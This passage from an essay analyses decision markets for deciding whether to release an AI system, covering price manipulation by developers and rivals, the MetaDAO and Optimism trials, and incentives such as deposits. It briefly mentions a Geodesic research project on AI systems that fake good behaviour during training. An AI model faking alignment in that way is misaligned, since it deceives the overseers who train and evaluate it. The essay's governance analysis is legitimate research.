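The developer could treat the prices as advice, let them block a release, or promise to follow them. Treating them as advice reintroduces selection bias if managers also act on confidential test results.

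A binding rule reduces this problem but gives the developer a strong reason to manipulate the price. The developer could spend about $208,000 on "No" shares to lower the release price from 8 cents to 6.5 cents and bring the difference below 2 points. If no other trader moved the price back, the developer would lose only about $1,700 on average.

Rivals could exploit an automatic veto. If the release contract correctly traded at 6 cents, a competitor could use about $43,000 to push the price to 10 cents and trigger the veto. The exchange would then return the money because the system wasn't released.

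In *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, Hanson suggests that decision makers using advisory markets focus on prices during an observation period that ends at a random time. Traders would then find it harder to exploit the last few minutes. The period should be short, because an unpredictable ending can bias conditional prices if important news might arrive before the period ends.

### Employees and outside traders

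An engineer who has seen the planner recommend a dangerous drug dose has information that outsiders need. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate information. This is a reasonable argument for letting the engineer trade, but employees may also own shares in the company. If a release would add $100,000 to the value of the engineer's shares, a possible $500 profit on "Yes" gives the engineer little reason to reveal a problem.

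Employees can also cause or hide incidents. A safer arrangement would let them bet, before the release decision, on what an outside tester will find. They would get paid for revealing a flaw without waiting for it to injure somebody. The tester and the panel should not trade.

Whether outsiders can bet real money may depend on the law. Wynn (2026), in *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules*, reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, has increasingly clashed with state regulators over who oversees prediction markets. According to K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), market participants have also asked whether the commission's proposals would add public-interest tests beyond those in the statute. A contract that pays when an AI system injures people might not pass such a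 test. A developer could use play money and prizes instead, but traders would then have less to lose.

### MetaDAO

In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson says that organisations were long unwilling to try decision markets because their decision-making is political, and that trials have begun only in the last few years. The longest-running example discussed here is MetaDAO, a decentralised organisation on the Solana blockchain. For each proposal, people trade MetaDAO's token in two markets, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, a proposal passes if the average price in the first market is at least 3% higher than in the second.

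An early guide from MetaDAO counted 15 completed proposals. In the most contentious, Ben Hawkins tried to buy tokens from the organisation at far below the market price. He put about $250,000 into getting the proposal passed, but it failed. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* presents this as evidence that futarchy resists manipulation. It is weak evidence about attackers with millions to gain, because Hawkins wanted only about $50,000 worth of tokens. The $250,000 also overstates what he lost, since any purchases he made in the "pass" market would have been cancelled when the proposal failed.

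Bankless reports that traders approved destroying some MetaDAO tokens against the team's wishes, and that a related fund, mtnCapital, closed and refunded its investors after a market vote. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* describes a market-approved token sale that raised $10 million, and reports that total trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 decentralised organisations by October 2026.

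People can still intervene. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* describes a group of key holders, any three of whom can remove or cancel proposals. MetaDAO's main contractor directs the group, and the same markets approve that contractor's budget. The software has also needed outside checks. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* found in 2024 that one proposal could settle another, and MetaDAO fixed the flaw.

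MetaDAO shows that an organisation can run on decision markets for years. It is weaker evidence that such markets can forecast safety, because its traders price a token they can sell within days, while traders in a release market would have to forecast injuries over two years.

### Optimism's grant contest

Optimism, a group of blockchain networks, ran a closer test in 2025. It asked traders to forecast how much each of 22 projects would grow over 84 days if it received a grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. Growth meant the increase in total value locked, roughly the money users had deposited. The five projects with the highest forecasts received grants, and Optimism's Grants Council ranked the same projects for comparison.

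Traders used play money. Optimism gave larger starting balances to people with a record in its governance and promised prizes to the best forecasters. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades and 430 participants, not counting 4,122 suspected bots that the organisers removed.

The market and the council had two of their top five projects in common. The three projects only in the market's top five grew by about $32.5 million more than the three only in the council's. But most of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point below the cut-off. The market's choices included the two best performers and the worst.

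The forecasts were poor. Traders predicted about $239 million of growth for the five winners, but one commenter put the actual figure at about $31 million. Rocket Pool ranked first, with a forecast of $59 million, but its recorded total stayed at zero, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits counted. Optimism suggests that traders using play money lost no real money by inflating their forecasts, and that some may have wanted to influence the grants.

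The contest also did not show that the grants caused growth. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the cut-off, where the fifth- and sixth-ranked projects had almost identical forecasts. The apparent effect of a grant was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for each project's earlier growth. Traders had forecast how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one, so the contest could favour projects that were going to grow anyway. A decision about releasing an AI system needs forecasts of what would happen both with and without the release.

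A council member objected that the council had received little more than a list of names, with no plans for spending the grants, and suggested random selection as a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), the organisers also had to recalculate the rankings and correct the prizes because a script had read a 790% profit as 7.9%.

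### Geodesic's research projects

Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes a play-money trial on Manifold. Geodesic, an AI safety startup, had nine research proposals in three groups and promised to choose the proposal with the best forecasts in each group. Traders, including the project mentors, bet on whether each project, if chosen, would produce a popular forum post or a paper, and whether the paper would get into a leading conference and earn ten citations.

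Geodesic averaged these forecasts, although some were conditional on others. Bolton Bailey, who ran the coin market on Manifold, compared two hypothetical projects in a comment:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of producing a paper | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of conference acceptance, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of ten citations, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Average used for the choice | 60% | 73% |
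| Overall chance of conference acceptance | 40% | 20% |

The rule picks project 2, although project 1 is twice as likely to reach a conference. Geodesic agreed this was a flaw but thought such cases unlikely, because a small team can usually produce a paper in nine months. Geodesic chose three projects, including one on whether AI systems that fake good behaviour during training keep their original goals.

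The citation contracts can take up to 21 months to settle, so the full results may not arrive until the summer of 2027. Even then, nobody will know how the six rejected projects would have done.

### Attacks that a developer could copy

The essay *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to pass a bad proposal in a market like MetaDAO's. In one example, a proposer asks for $300,000 to do work that costs $180,000. The token would be worth $0.99 if the proposal passed and the work wasn't done, but the proposer buys enough to hold its price at $1.02. If other traders sell 4 million tokens, skipping the work loses the proposer $120,000, which is less than the work costs, so they skip it. If traders sell 10 million, skipping it would lose them $300,000, so they do the work. An AI developer could similarly promise to monitor its system after release, then do so only if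 enough people had bet on an incident.

Secrecy also helps a bad proposal. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that a vague proposal is bad. Betting against it would earn $26,000 if it is bad, but lose $60,000 if the missing details turn out to be good. The sceptic expects to lose $8,400 and doesn't bet, even though the proposal is probably bad. Outsiders would face the same problem with a developer that kept its test results confidential.

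A threat can get a bad proposal approved even when prices are accurate. In the essay's example, a company asks for a $500,000 contract that is worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its existing services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the token's value under rejection by more than the wasteful contract lowers it under approval, so the proposal passes. Similarly, a developer could threaten to stop fixing an older system unless reviewers let it release a new one.

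One commenter thought traders would resist, because giving in once would invite more demands. The commenter would discount the token by 5% to 10% after such a proposal passed, even if the direct loss were only 1% or 2%. The essay's author replied that the same rule would apply to every later proposal, so passing one would not necessarily make the next more likely to pass. The essay recommends reviewers who can reject vague proposals and threats, but notes that they could also favour their own proposals. For an AI release, reviewers should at least require the developer to publish its test results and sign enforceable commitments before trading opens.

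### Holding back payment

Cities could also give the developer a reason to reduce risk by holding back part of its payment. Suppose a trustee keeps $2 million until the release contract settles, then pays the developer only if there has been no serious incident. If an incident costs $100 million, reducing the risk from 8% to 5% would be worth $3 million to the public but only $60,000 to the developer. To match the developer's incentive to the public's, the trustee would have to hold the full $100 million, and few developers could afford to go without that much until the contract settles.

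The deposit also gives the developer a reason to hide incidents. If reporting an incident costs the developer its $2 million deposit, and a hidden incident has a 40% chance of being discovered, hiding it saves $1.2 million on average. An additional fine for concealment would have to exceed $3 million to remove that advantage. If prompt reporting cost only half the deposit, a fine of just over $500,000 would be enough, but the developer would have less reason to prevent incidents.

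Traders will anticipate concealment. If they expect half of all serious incidents to stay hidden, the release price falls from 8 cents to 4 and the delay price from 5 to 2.5. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, so the rule recommends release. Independent monitoring therefore has to be in place before trading starts, and the developer should not control the logs or choose which complaints the panel sees.

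Instead of leaving a deposit, the developer could be required to buy 2 million "No" shares at 92 cents and hold them until settlement. It would gain $160,000 if nothing went wrong and lose $1.84 million if something did. On average, a developer that knew the risk was 5% would gain $60,000, while one that knew it was 12% would lose $80,000. This could discourage a developer from releasing the riskier system, though not if early release was worth millions. The developer would have to buy the shares from the sponsor after the decision, so that the purchase did not move the price. It would also have to be barred from cancelling its risk by betting on "Yes" elsewhere.

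MetaDAO has used a different kind of delayed payment. According to Blockworks, its two founders would receive 2% of the token supply for each $1 billion increase in its market value, up to 10%, locked for four years. They gain if the value rises but face no extra penalty if it collapses, which can encourage risky decisions. An AI developer paid this way for adoption would have the same incentive, so its deposit should be large enough to make a serious failure expensive.

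### When to use the price

An advisory market can be useful even if managers sometimes ignore it. If the release price jumps from 5 to 12 cents after a test, reviewers can ask what traders noticed. Outsiders could also register disagreement without having to persuade the developer's managers. To give the advice some effect, the developer could promise that a difference above 2 points would trigger a 30-day review and a published explanation. A rival could still force a review but couldn't delay the release indefinitely.

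A bad price from a thin market can be worse than no price. With only three active traders, a price of 3 cents may mean that nobody has looked for problems, yet the developer could advertise it as evidence of safety. K&L Gates notes that interested parties may trade to influence public perceptions as well as to make money. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* found that few people took part in many organisations' decision markets, and Optimism's contest produced badly wrong forecasts even with 430 participants.

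Reviewers can also test a release market with small secret trades. If other traders don't correct the price, reviewers should ignore a low price. A high price may still justify looking for a problem, since a false alarm leads only to a short investigation.
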